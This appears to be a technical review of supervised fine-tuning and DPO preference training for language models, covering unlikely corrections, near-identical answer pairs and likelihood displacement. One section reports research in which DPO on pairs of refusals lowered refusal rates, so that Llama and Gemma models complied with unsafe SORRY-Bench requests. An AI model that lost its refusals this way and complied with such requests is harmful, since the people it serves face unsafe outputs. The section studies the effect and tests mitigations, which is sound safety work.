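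In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues pooled 33 solutions to each problem and trained students on the one with the lowest NLL. Compared with a random choice, this changed the five students' scores by −0.6 to +3.2 points, while choosing by their own measure raised the scores by 6.4 to 8.4 points. The measure divides the average rank of the target's tokens by their average NLL. A token has rank 1 if the model gives it the highest probability, and ranks above 100 count as 100. A low value indicates text that the model would probably not write, but whose tokens still rank near the top of its predictions.

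This measure gives good scores to some of the tokens that Diao and colleagues blame for forgetting. Suppose a token has probability 0.01 and ranks second to one at 0.98. Its NLL is 4.6, so its ratio is about 0.4, much better than the 2.9 of the best training set for Qwen-2.5-7B, but it is also a clear confident conflict. The two findings are compatible, because Yang and colleagues looked mainly at how well students reasoned about mathematics after training, while Diao and colleagues also measured what the models lost elsewhere. The tokens a model learns most from may also disturb its other abilities.

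## Preference training when the better answer is unlikely

SFT can make an unlikely answer more likely by training on it for longer. Preference training is based on an objective that penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, so a correction that the reference model would almost never write is harder to learn. Some researchers have concluded that DPO can't learn such corrections at all.

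### How much reward an unlikely answer needs

The best policy under DPO's objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaling is the same for an edited answer $y_w$ and the draft $y_l$, so it cancels in a comparison of the two:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

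Suppose an editor changes a long answer so much that the new version is 100 nats less likely than the draft. The first term on the right is then −100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the edited answer's reward must be 10 higher than the draft's for the best policy to write both equally often. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means people prefer the draft in only about one in 22,000 comparisons. Even a strong preference for the edited answer, such as 88%, would give it a reward advantage of only 2, and the best policy would still make it 80 nats less likely than the draft.

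A smaller $\beta$ makes this much easier. At $\beta = 0.01$, a reward advantage of 1 is enough, which corresponds to a preference rate of 73%. Repeated rounds of training have the same effect. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that $N$ rounds at a given $\beta$, each using the previous round's optimal policy as its reference model, lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta/N$. With a reward advantage of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, each round raises the edited answer by 10 nats relative to the draft, so the two are equally likely after ten rounds.

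The formula gives the best policy for a known reward, but DPO has only a record of which answer won. If the edited answer wins every recorded comparison, no finite reward advantage minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the advantage grows. The 100 nats are therefore not a fixed barrier in DPO itself. Whether the edited answer becomes as likely as the other depends on how long training continues and how strongly it favors the edited answer.

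### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

One remedy is to make the corrections more likely before preference training begins. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, tested this with a method called OPA-DPO, where OPA stands for on-policy alignment. They used the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and 4,800 prompts with images, each of which already had a good answer in an existing dataset. The method has four steps:

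1. LLaVA answers each prompt.
2. GPT-4V, a stronger model that can read images, checks the answer sentence by sentence against the picture and the dataset's answer. It scores each sentence and corrects the false ones with as few changes as possible.
3. SFT trains LLaVA on both the corrected answers and the dataset's answers.
4. DPO starts from the SFT model, which also becomes the reference model. It trains on pairs in which LLaVA's draft is the rejected answer and either the corrected answer or the dataset's answer is the preferred one.

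The DPO step also weights sentences by GPT-4V's judgements, and its loss has two further terms. The first makes good answers more likely given the real image than given one with 30% of its pixels masked. The second discourages the model from making good answers less likely.

Yang and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of descriptions containing invented objects for two of them, AMBER (1,004 images) and Object HalBench (300 images).

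| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

Combining SFT and DPO clearly works best, as it did in the first translation study. It is less clear whether SFT made DPO more effective, as the theory predicts it should. For the 7B model on AMBER, SFT alone lowered the rate by 11.5 points and DPO alone by 12.1, and together they lowered it by 23.1, just under the sum of the two. The combined reduction exceeds the sum only for the 13B model on AMBER, though further reductions become harder as the rate falls. DPO alone improved both models substantially, so the corrections were useful even when the reference model had not been trained on them.

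Some of the improvement comes from the model saying less. The 7B model's descriptions mentioned 51.6% of the objects in AMBER's pictures before training and 47.9% after both stages. The figure rose slightly after SFT, then fell after DPO. In one example, the fully trained model describes a man sitting on steps but leaves out the phone he is looking at. Accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because the model answered "yes" less often.

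The strongest earlier method in the comparison, RLAIF-V, used 16,000 pairs of answers, all written by the model being trained. Its 7B model invented objects in 16.2% of descriptions on AMBER and 16.0% on Object HalBench. OPA-DPO did better on both with fewer than a third as many examples. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, RLAIF-V had the lower hallucination rate, at 38% against 45% for OPA-DPO. Edited answers can therefore compete with a model's own answers in preference training, at least when SFT comes first.

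### Can DPO never learn an unlikely answer?

Yang and colleagues argue that a policy trained with DPO's objective can "never" learn a preferred answer whose probability under the reference model is near zero, because giving it any noticeable probability would make the KL divergence infinite. This is a stronger claim than saying that SFT helps.

This is true if the reference probability is exactly zero. But softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every possible answer has a positive probability too. Software can rule out unlikely tokens while sampling, as Yang and colleagues did when they collected LLaVA's drafts, but the DPO loss uses the model's full probabilities.

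If the reference model gives an answer a positive probability, the KL divergence is finite and can be small. Suppose that probability is $e^{-100}$ and training raises it to 1%. The answer then contributes $0.01 \times (100 - 4.6)$, or about 0.95 nats, to the divergence. With $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the objective by less than 0.1, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer's reward is high enough.

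The definition of "off-policy" in this argument is also a problem. Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if its reference probability exceeds a small threshold, and *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a later method for vision-language models, adopts the same definition. But an ordinary 200-token sample may have a probability of $e^{-60}$, and any fixed threshold low enough to include it would also include many short answers that the model would practically never write. The difference in log-probability between the edited answer and the draft is more informative, and may be only a few nats for a short edit. The correction in the earlier example, which is 6 nats less likely, needs a reward advantage of only 0.6.

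Experiments with text models also show that DPO can make preferred answers more likely when other models wrote them. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tracked the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers during DPO in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With the much smaller Pythia-1.4B and a different dataset, both became less likely. Tajwar and colleagues think the preferred answers became more likely with Mistral because it had more capacity and the answers in each of its training pairs differed more in meaning.

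The Mistral model in this counterexample had already gone through SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, so the preferred answers may not have been extremely unlikely under the model. The result shows that DPO can teach a model answers from another source, but not how unlikely those answers can be for the training to work.

Matrenok and colleagues offer a second counterexample with their method, QRPO, which fits the same kind of best policy but trains on single answers with scores. An answer's score is the share of the reference model's answers that do no better. In theory, at $\beta = 0.1$, an answer should become more likely if it scores above about 0.77. The preferred answers in their dataset averaged 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. During training, the preferred answers became more likely after an initial dip, and the rejected ones became less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.01 or below, where the threshold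 is at least 0.95, both became less likely.

### Does the gradient vanish?

Yang and colleagues' second argument is about training speed. For one pair, the DPO gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)$$

The weight $w$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. Yang and colleagues argue that the implied reward for an off-policy answer, $\beta\Delta_w$, tends to become very large after one update. The weight then falls to nearly zero, and learning stops while the answer is still too unlikely for the model to write. *P$^2$-DPO* repeats the argument, saying that the implied reward goes to infinity as the reference probability in its denominator approaches zero.

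The implied reward depends on the ratio of the current probability to the reference probability, and the two are equal at the start of training, however small they are. An answer with probability $e^{-500}$ therefore starts with an implied reward of zero, as a likely answer does. At $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer's log-probability has to rise by 46 nats relative to the draft's before the weight falls to 0.01. If the draft's probability stays the same, a 100-token answer has to gain almost half a nat per token, far more than one small update would normally achieve.

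Yang and colleagues' own measurements also count against a sudden jump. They found that DPO without SFT hardly changed the average log-probability of the tokens in 200 heavily revised answers. If the implied reward had become large, that average would have risen noticeably. The weight could also have fallen because the drafts became much less likely, but that would be a different mechanism.

The argument is correct that DPO can reduce a pair's training weight too early. The table shows this weight as an edited answer catches up with the draft, starting from a log-probability 100 nats lower.

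| Gain on the draft (nats) | Nats still behind | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the training signal has almost disappeared by the halfway point. The gain can also come entirely from making the draft less likely, which leaves the edited answer no more likely than before. Both problems develop during training, and a smaller $\beta$ greatly reduces the first.

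In OPA-DPO, SFT moved the model towards the corrections much more than DPO did. On the revised answers, the 7B model's average KL divergence from the original was 0.276 nats per token after SFT alone and 0.039 after DPO alone. When DPO followed SFT, it moved the model only 0.025 nats from the SFT model. DPO therefore changed the model little in both cases, even after SFT had made the preferred answers fairly likely. A simple explanation is the learning rate, which in the full recipe started twenty times lower for DPO than for SFT.

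### Do the model's own errors survive?

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* that a model's most likely false token stays dominant after training on off-policy answers. Their proof covers one position in the text, where the model favours a false token $h$ and training raises the probability of a target token. They conclude that, for any token $c$ other than these two, the probability gap $p_h - p_c$ never shrinks.

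Even if this were right, it would not show that the error survives, because it leaves out the target token. To correct the error, the target only has to become more likely than the false token, and training pushes directly towards that. Suppose that after "It shows phases because", a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the token that leads to the Earth's shadow, 0.3 to the target and 0.1 to a third token. Applying the logit changes from the previous section once, at full strength, changes these probabilities to 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09, so the target is now the most likely. The false token is still more likely than the third one, but that no longer matters much when the model picks its most likely token.

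The example also contradicts the proof's conclusion, since the gap between the false token and the third one fell from 0.5 to 0.23. The conclusion is wrong because of a sign error in the proof's last step. The proof's own update equation subtracts a nonnegative quantity from the gap, so the gap can only shrink or stay the same. A weaker result does hold in this simplified model, where small updates keep the false token ahead of the other non-target tokens.

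The proof also uses the SFT loss and assumes that only the network's last layer changes, so it doesn't directly describe DPO. Its equations are the same whether or not the model sampled the correct token itself, so they can't explain why on-policy answers would work better.

The experiments are more convincing than the theory. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in two rounds of DPO. In the first, the preferred answers came from existing datasets and the rejected ones were LLaVA's own answers with hallucinations. In the second, LLaVA wrote five new answers per prompt, and a classifier chose the one least likely to contain a hallucination as the preferred answer and the one most likely to as the rejected answer. They dropped prompts where all five answers were good or all were bad. They then repeated the second round with the dataset's answers in place of LLaVA's preferred answers, and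 changed nothing else about the pairs.

| Training | Object HalBench, descriptions with invented objects (%) | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 61 |
| First round | 48.7 | 50 |
| Second round, dataset's answers preferred | 24.3 | 48 |
| Second round, LLaVA's own answers preferred | 13.7 | 34 |

LLaVA's own answers worked better on both tests. The comparison is cleaner than most because the prompts and rejected answers were the same, but the two sets of preferred answers may still differ in length, style and difficulty as well as likelihood. Training the model to prefer the dataset's answers halved the rate of invented objects on Object HalBench, which contradicts the claim that off-policy training can't remove a model's habitual errors, but it brought almost no improvement on MMHal-Bench.

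The full method, which gives more weight to pairs the model is unsure about, improved the last row to 12.3% and 30%. Yu and colleagues also compared it with OPA-DPO, which relies on edited answers. For the 7B models, OPA-DPO had the lower rate on AMBER (11.4% against 13.6%), but the on-policy method had the lower rates on the other two tests. But like rejection sampling, the on-policy method gains nothing from a prompt where every answer is wrong.

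### When text models do better with their own answers

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) tested whether the source of an answer is a reasonable indicator of how likely a model is to produce it. On 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, every starting model tended to assign higher probability to its own answers than to the dataset's.

*CroCo* (2026) tunes multilingual models on pairs of their own answers and also tests pairs written by another model. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own pairs. With pairs from the smaller aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and often gained nothing or lost slightly. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the data matters here and its quality does not. That seems too strong, because a 3-billion-parameter model's preferred answers may be no better than what a 9-billion-parameter model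 already writes. DPO on the borrowed pairs still did better than SFT on borrowed answers.

The quality of the dataset's answers made a clear difference in Matrenok and colleagues' experiments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two datasets. Magpie-Air contains answers from a stronger model, while UltraFeedback's answers are generally worse than the Llama model's own. For each dataset, they compared training on the existing answers with training on pairs made from the best and worst of six answers by the starting model. They also tried SFT on the dataset's preferred answers before DPO. The table gives reward-model scores adjusted for answer length.

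| Training | Magpie-Air | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1518 | 0.1294 |
| SFT only | 0.1648 | 0.1219 |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 0.1780 | 0.1455 |
| DPO on the model's own pairs | 0.1706 | 0.1493 |
| SFT, then DPO on the dataset's pairs | 0.1904 | 0.1443 |
| SFT, then DPO on the model's own pairs | 0.1903 | 0.1451 |

Without SFT, preference training on Magpie-Air worked better with the stronger model's answers than with the model's own, while the reverse was true on UltraFeedback. Running SFT before preference training helped on Magpie-Air but slightly hurt on UltraFeedback, where imitating the preferred answers had already made the model worse. On Magpie-Air, SFT improved the results even more with the model's own pairs than with the dataset's. Making off-policy answers more likely can't explain that improvement, since the model wrote the answers in its own pairs. SFT more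 likely helped by giving the model better answers of its own to compare.

The choice of $\beta$ mattered too, much as the formula for the best policy suggests. In a separate experiment with QRPO on Magpie-Air, the model's own answers worked better at $\beta = 0.1$ if the researchers used enough samples to estimate the scores. The best result of all came from the dataset's answers at $\beta = 0.003$. A low $\beta$ lets the model change enough to use much better answers, but it also protects less against unwanted changes. Matrenok and colleagues saw some models trained this way improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, and they warn against such low values when a model has to stay good at many tasks.

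Tajwar and colleagues varied how far the best answers were from the model's usual ones, using artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length. When the best length was close to the model's usual one, fresh samples from the current policy made little difference, and DPO did about as well as SFT on the preferred answers. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the model rarely wrote, fresh samples helped considerably. DPO on fixed pairs also had its largest advantage over SFT there, and it still beat SFT when the researchers had truncated 95% of the answers in the dataset to lengths unusual for the model. DPO on fresh samples did best.

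This mixed picture fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results, in which the best source of preferred answers depended on the preference loss.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) compares preference training before and after distillation, which trains a model to imitate another one and can narrow the range of answers it gives. With fixed off-policy pairs, DPO reached a higher average reward in nearly all settings when it came before distillation. The paper's explanation is that DPO can shift probability towards the preferred answers when the model still gives some probability to many kinds of answers. Developers may therefore find it harder to teach a model the same corrections once they have narrowed its range of answers.

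Sampling new answers throughout training takes a lot of labor or compute, because a person or a reward model has to judge them as they appear. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise, in which the developer samples one batch of answers before training and mixes the resulting pairs with existing off-policy pairs.

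## Preference training when the two answers are nearly identical

A lightly edited answer avoids much of the trouble with unlikely targets, because it shares most of its words with a draft the model wrote. But DPO trains the model only on the contrast between the two answers, so when they are almost the same, it can widen the gap between their probabilities while making both less likely.

### Which words cancel

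For one pair, a DPO update moves the network's weights in the direction

$$\beta\,w\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right]$$

where the $w$ in front of the brackets is the pair's training weight. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that $\beta$ scales every token's term equally, so a comma counts as much as the word that corrects a mistake.

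The corrected Moon answer and its draft both begin "The Moon circles the Earth about once a month. It shows phases because". At each position in this opening, the two answers have the same token and the same preceding text, so the two terms are identical and their difference is exactly zero.

Both answers also end with "At full Moon it stands opposite the Sun in the sky." These words don't cancel, because they follow different text. Training makes the sentence more likely after the correct explanation and less likely after the false one, even though the editor didn't change it. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive both results for pairs of JSON records (data with named fields) that differ in only a few labels. They call the spread of training signal over unimportant tokens "gradient dilution".

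The shared ending can also become less likely in the corrected answer. Suppose the model gives its next word a probability of 0.9 after the correction and 0.6 after the false sentence. DPO then pushes the word's logit up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.4 in the second. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the larger push outweighs the smaller in both, and the word loses probability even after the correction. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a simplified model and two answers that differ in one token. The tokens before the difference keep their probabilities, and those after it become less likely. The effect could go the other way for an edited draft, because the model wrote the ending to follow its own sentence and may give it a lower probability after the editor's.

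In a real network, the probability of the shared opening can change too, since training on everything else alters the same weights. This change doesn't affect the DPO loss because it shifts the log-probabilities of both answers equally.

### A lower loss and a less likely answer

Suppose the preferred answer starts with a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one with −18. Training lowers these to −24 and −30. The preferred answer has lost 4 nats and the rejected one 12, so $\Delta_w-\Delta_l$ is 8. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to $-\log\sigma(0.8)=0.37$. The model now ranks the two answers correctly, but the preferred one is about 55 times less likely than before.

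Yuan and colleagues worked out when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small update,

$$\text{change in }\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\text{change in }\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive. The gap between the answers never shrinks, but either answer can move in either direction. A made-up example with only two weights shows how little it takes. The first number in each gradient stands for what the answers have in common, and the second for the correction.

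| Preferred gradient | Rejected gradient | Change in preferred (units of C) | Change in rejected (units of C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (10, −1) | +2 | −2 |
| (10, 1) | (12, −1) | −18 | −26 |
| (12, 1) | (10, −1) | +26 | +18 |

In the first row, the common parts match, and DPO makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, as intended. In the second, the rejected answer's common part is slightly larger, and this difference outweighs the correction, so both answers become less likely. The third row has the opposite imbalance, so both become more likely. Yuan and colleagues often found larger gradients for the rejected answer, as in the second row.

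Other pairs in the dataset can add to the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended. When training used many pairs, updates from one pair also affected related answers in others. The paper suggests this as a possible cause of likelihood displacement.

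### From "No" to "Yes"

Likelihood displacement can occur even with a single training prompt and one-token answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this with three models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers ran SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO. The table shows average probabilities over ten runs, each with a different prompt, at the point where the preferred token's probability had fallen the most.

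| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token before | Preferred token at its lowest | Examples of tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | "yes" |

The shift in the last row is harmless, since the probability went to other ways of writing the same word. In the first three rows, much of it went to words with a different or opposite meaning. SFT on the preferred answers, which often helps when those answers are unlikely, did not prevent this. Models trained without SFT showed similar results.

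The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. To compute each token's logit, it compares the hidden embedding with another list of numbers, the token's unembedding. The better the two match, the higher the logit. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for agreement and one for how plain the word is. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1, −1) and "Yes" is (1, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2). The shared disagreement cancels, so training only pushes towards plainer words. One unit of this push raises the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 4. A real model has thousands of dimensions and also adjusts its unembeddings, but the same kind of cancellation can occur.

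### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of an answer. If $H_w$ is this sum for the preferred answer and $H_l$ for the rejected one,

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients, and it requires only one pass through the model per answer.

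To test the score on UltraFeedback, the researchers sorted the pairs by CHES, took five groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking, and trained a model on each group with DPO. The preferred answers' probability changed in strict order of score, falling most in the highest-scoring group and rising in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. In almost all the groups chosen by edit distance, the preferred answers became more likely.

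Light edits may still be unsafe. UltraFeedback pairs answers written separately by different models, so few of its pairs resemble a draft and its correction. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that two answers look alike. Identical answers score zero, and in the highest-scoring pairs the rejected answer is often longer than the preferred one. A developer with edited answers would do better to calculate the scores than to guess them from the number of changed words.

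### Training that weakened refusals

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can make a model less safe. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had each model write two answers to every prompt. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred to any other answer. When both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. The preferred answers were all unedited samples from the model in training, and for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals.

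After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Training had lowered the probability of the preferred refusals, and the models complied with some requests they had previously refused.

The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Training on these pairs prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall but raised the rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rates fall again.

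Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit without computing scores, by keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer.

These results are a reason for caution with edited answers, though the two cases differ somewhat. Choosing between two adequate refusals teaches a model little about whether to refuse, but an equally small edit that replaces a false explanation with a true one gives the model something worth learning.

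### Ways to hold up the preferred answer

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, but *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the right weight for the SFT term is hard to find. With $\beta=0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT gradient on the preferred answer is at least ten times the DPO gradient, and its share grows as the weight DPO gives the pair shrinks. The model may then move far from the reference model. A much smaller SFT weight leaves the original problem in place.

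Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much lowering the rejected answer's probability can reduce the loss. It replaces that probability with a mixture of the current and reference probabilities. In the earlier example, the rejected answer fell by 12 nats, but with an equal mixture only about 0.7 of that enters the loss. The preferred answer's 4-nat fall then outweighs it, so the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.87 instead of falling to 0.37. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the preferred answer keeps at least half its starting probability if the loss never rises during training. With a whole dataset, the average loss can fall while some pairs get worse, so some preferred answers may lose more than half.

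Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's term by a number below 1. Their theory and experiments show that, compared with DPO, this raises the preferred answer's probability but usually leaves a smaller gap between the two answers. They recommend a number close to 1. In the worked example, even 0.75 would let the loss fall to 0.47, so the method weakens the incentive to lower both answers' probabilities but does not remove it.

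Other methods change the balance between raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's. *BPO* (2025) balances the two explicitly, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence used to derive DPO's loss.

Fodeh and colleagues protect individual tokens when training a model to extract facts from text as JSON records, where one wrong label can spoil an otherwise correct record. They use the correct record as the preferred answer and make the rejected one by adding, removing or changing an entry. Some of these errors copy mistakes the model made on a validation set, and experts supplied the rest. Their method, TAB-PO, adds an SFT-style term only for preferred tokens to which the model gives low probability. On SciERC, a dataset of scientific text, it improved the scores for labels and links by 11.6% relative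 to SFT and beat every other version of DPO they compared. The method suits records especially well because there is usually one right label, while in ordinary prose a low-probability token may just be an unusual choice of word.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, avoid the DPO loss altogether on difficult pairs. These are pairs in which the reference model gives both answers similar likelihoods. Their method, ComPO, has four steps:

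1. An existing method such as DPO trains the model on the clearer pairs.
2. The software makes many small random changes to the model's output layer.
3. For each change, it checks whether the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely.
4. It combines these yes-or-no results into one update.

ComPO improved on existing methods across several model families, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement. Unlike Razin and colleagues' filter, it can still use the difficult pairs. But it needs many trial changes to estimate a direction that ordinary training gets from a single gradient.

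### The case for small differences

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue for using similar answers despite the trouble they cause. Two separately written answers may differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy all at once, and the preference doesn't show which of these mattered (a credit assignment problem). Making the second answer a minimal revision of the first removes most of the irrelevant differences, so more of what remains is worth learning.

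Their experiment used the same 32,000 prompts for four sets of pairs:

- **Revision:** Llama-3-8B-Instruct's draft loses to GPT-4-turbo's revision of it. They call this method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).
- **Llama's own answers:** GPT-4-turbo chooses between two answers from Llama.
- **Other models' answers:** Both answers come from other models. About 80% of the preferred ones came from models weaker than Llama.
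- **Fresh stronger answer:** Llama's draft loses to an answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch.

They trained Llama on each set with DPO and with two versions of their own loss, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). APO-zero, which produced the 7.65-point gain at the best checkpoint, is designed to make preferred answers more likely. APO-down is designed to make both preferred and rejected answers less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected ones. The table shows the average change in MixEval-Hard score, in points, over the 18 checkpoints of each run.

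| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (CLAIR) | −1.68 | 2.93 | −5.22 |
| Llama's own answers | 0.56 | 0.02 | 1.60 |
| Other models' answers | −0.74 | −1.99 | 0.64 |
| Fresh stronger answer | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

Training on revisions with APO-zero also did best on average. The fresh answers are the important control, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred text in both cases. Fresh answers did worse than revisions with every preference loss in the table.

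The fresh answers were no worse than the revisions as text to imitate. On a later version of the benchmark, SFT gained an average of 2.73 points from the fresh answers and 0.92 from the revisions, while DPO lost 4.40 points with the fresh answers and gained 2.77 with the revisions. The best checkpoints showed the same reversal. (The later version is the safer comparison because the paper gives identical SFT results for the revisions and Llama's own answers on the first version, which may be a copying error.) The reversal is good evidence that the contrast with the draft mattered, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues claim. However, the two sets also differ in how close the preferred answers are to Llama's own writing, which could explain part of the reversal.

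The 7.65 points make the advantage over other kinds of pairs look larger than it is. On the later version, training on revisions with APO-zero gave an average gain of 4.39 points, compared with at most 3.52 for other models' answers and 3.06 for Llama's own, both with APO-down. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers, training on Llama's own answers gave a larger gain (7.63 points) than training on revisions did with any loss function (at most 5.08).

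### How anchoring works

The APO-zero loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)+\sigma(\beta\Delta_l)$$

In DPO, one shared weight sets how strongly training pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. APO-zero weights the two pushes separately, each in proportion to $\delta(r)=\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, where $r$ is $\beta\Delta_w$ for the preferred answer and $\beta\Delta_l$ for the rejected one. $\delta(r)$ is largest, at 0.25, when an answer's probability has not changed, and it shrinks as the probability moves away from its starting value. APO-zero always pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down.

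At the start of training, both pushes have strength 0.25, so APO-zero's first update goes in the same direction as DPO's. The directions diverge as the rejected answer becomes less likely. In the earlier example, where the preferred answer had lost 4 nats and the rejected one 12, APO-zero would push the preferred answer up with strength 0.24 and the rejected one down with strength 0.18. Once the rejected answer had lost 40 nats, its push would fall to 0.02, and nearly all the remaining training would go into raising the preferred answer.

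The pushes on the words before the first difference then stop cancelling as well. The upward push from one answer is stronger than the downward push from the other, so training starts to raise the probability of the text the two answers share.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw a similar pattern on held-out pairs, where DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and later like APO-down. Anchoring sets the direction in which the loss pushes each answer's probability, but it can't guarantee that the probability moves that way, because both answers depend on the same weights. In the worked example, the APO-zero loss would fall from 0 to −0.17, so the change would count as an improvement under APO-zero too.

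The direction also has to suit the data. APO-down worked better when weaker models had written most of the preferred answers, since there is little reason to train a model to write more like a weaker one. It did badly on the revisions, which were mostly better than what Llama could write.

### Editing one answer towards the other

Developers can make the two answers in an existing preference pair more alike. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, had GPT-4 edit each losing answer, using the winning one as a guide, in a step they call "bridging". The edited answer replaces the original winner, and the losing answer stays unchanged. Their full method also gives extra weight to the changed words, but they tested bridging with ordinary DPO too.

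| Test | DPO on original pairs | DPO on bridged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, accuracy (%) | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Mathematics, accuracy (%) | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length (%) | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted win rate (%) | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 17.6 | 16.8 |

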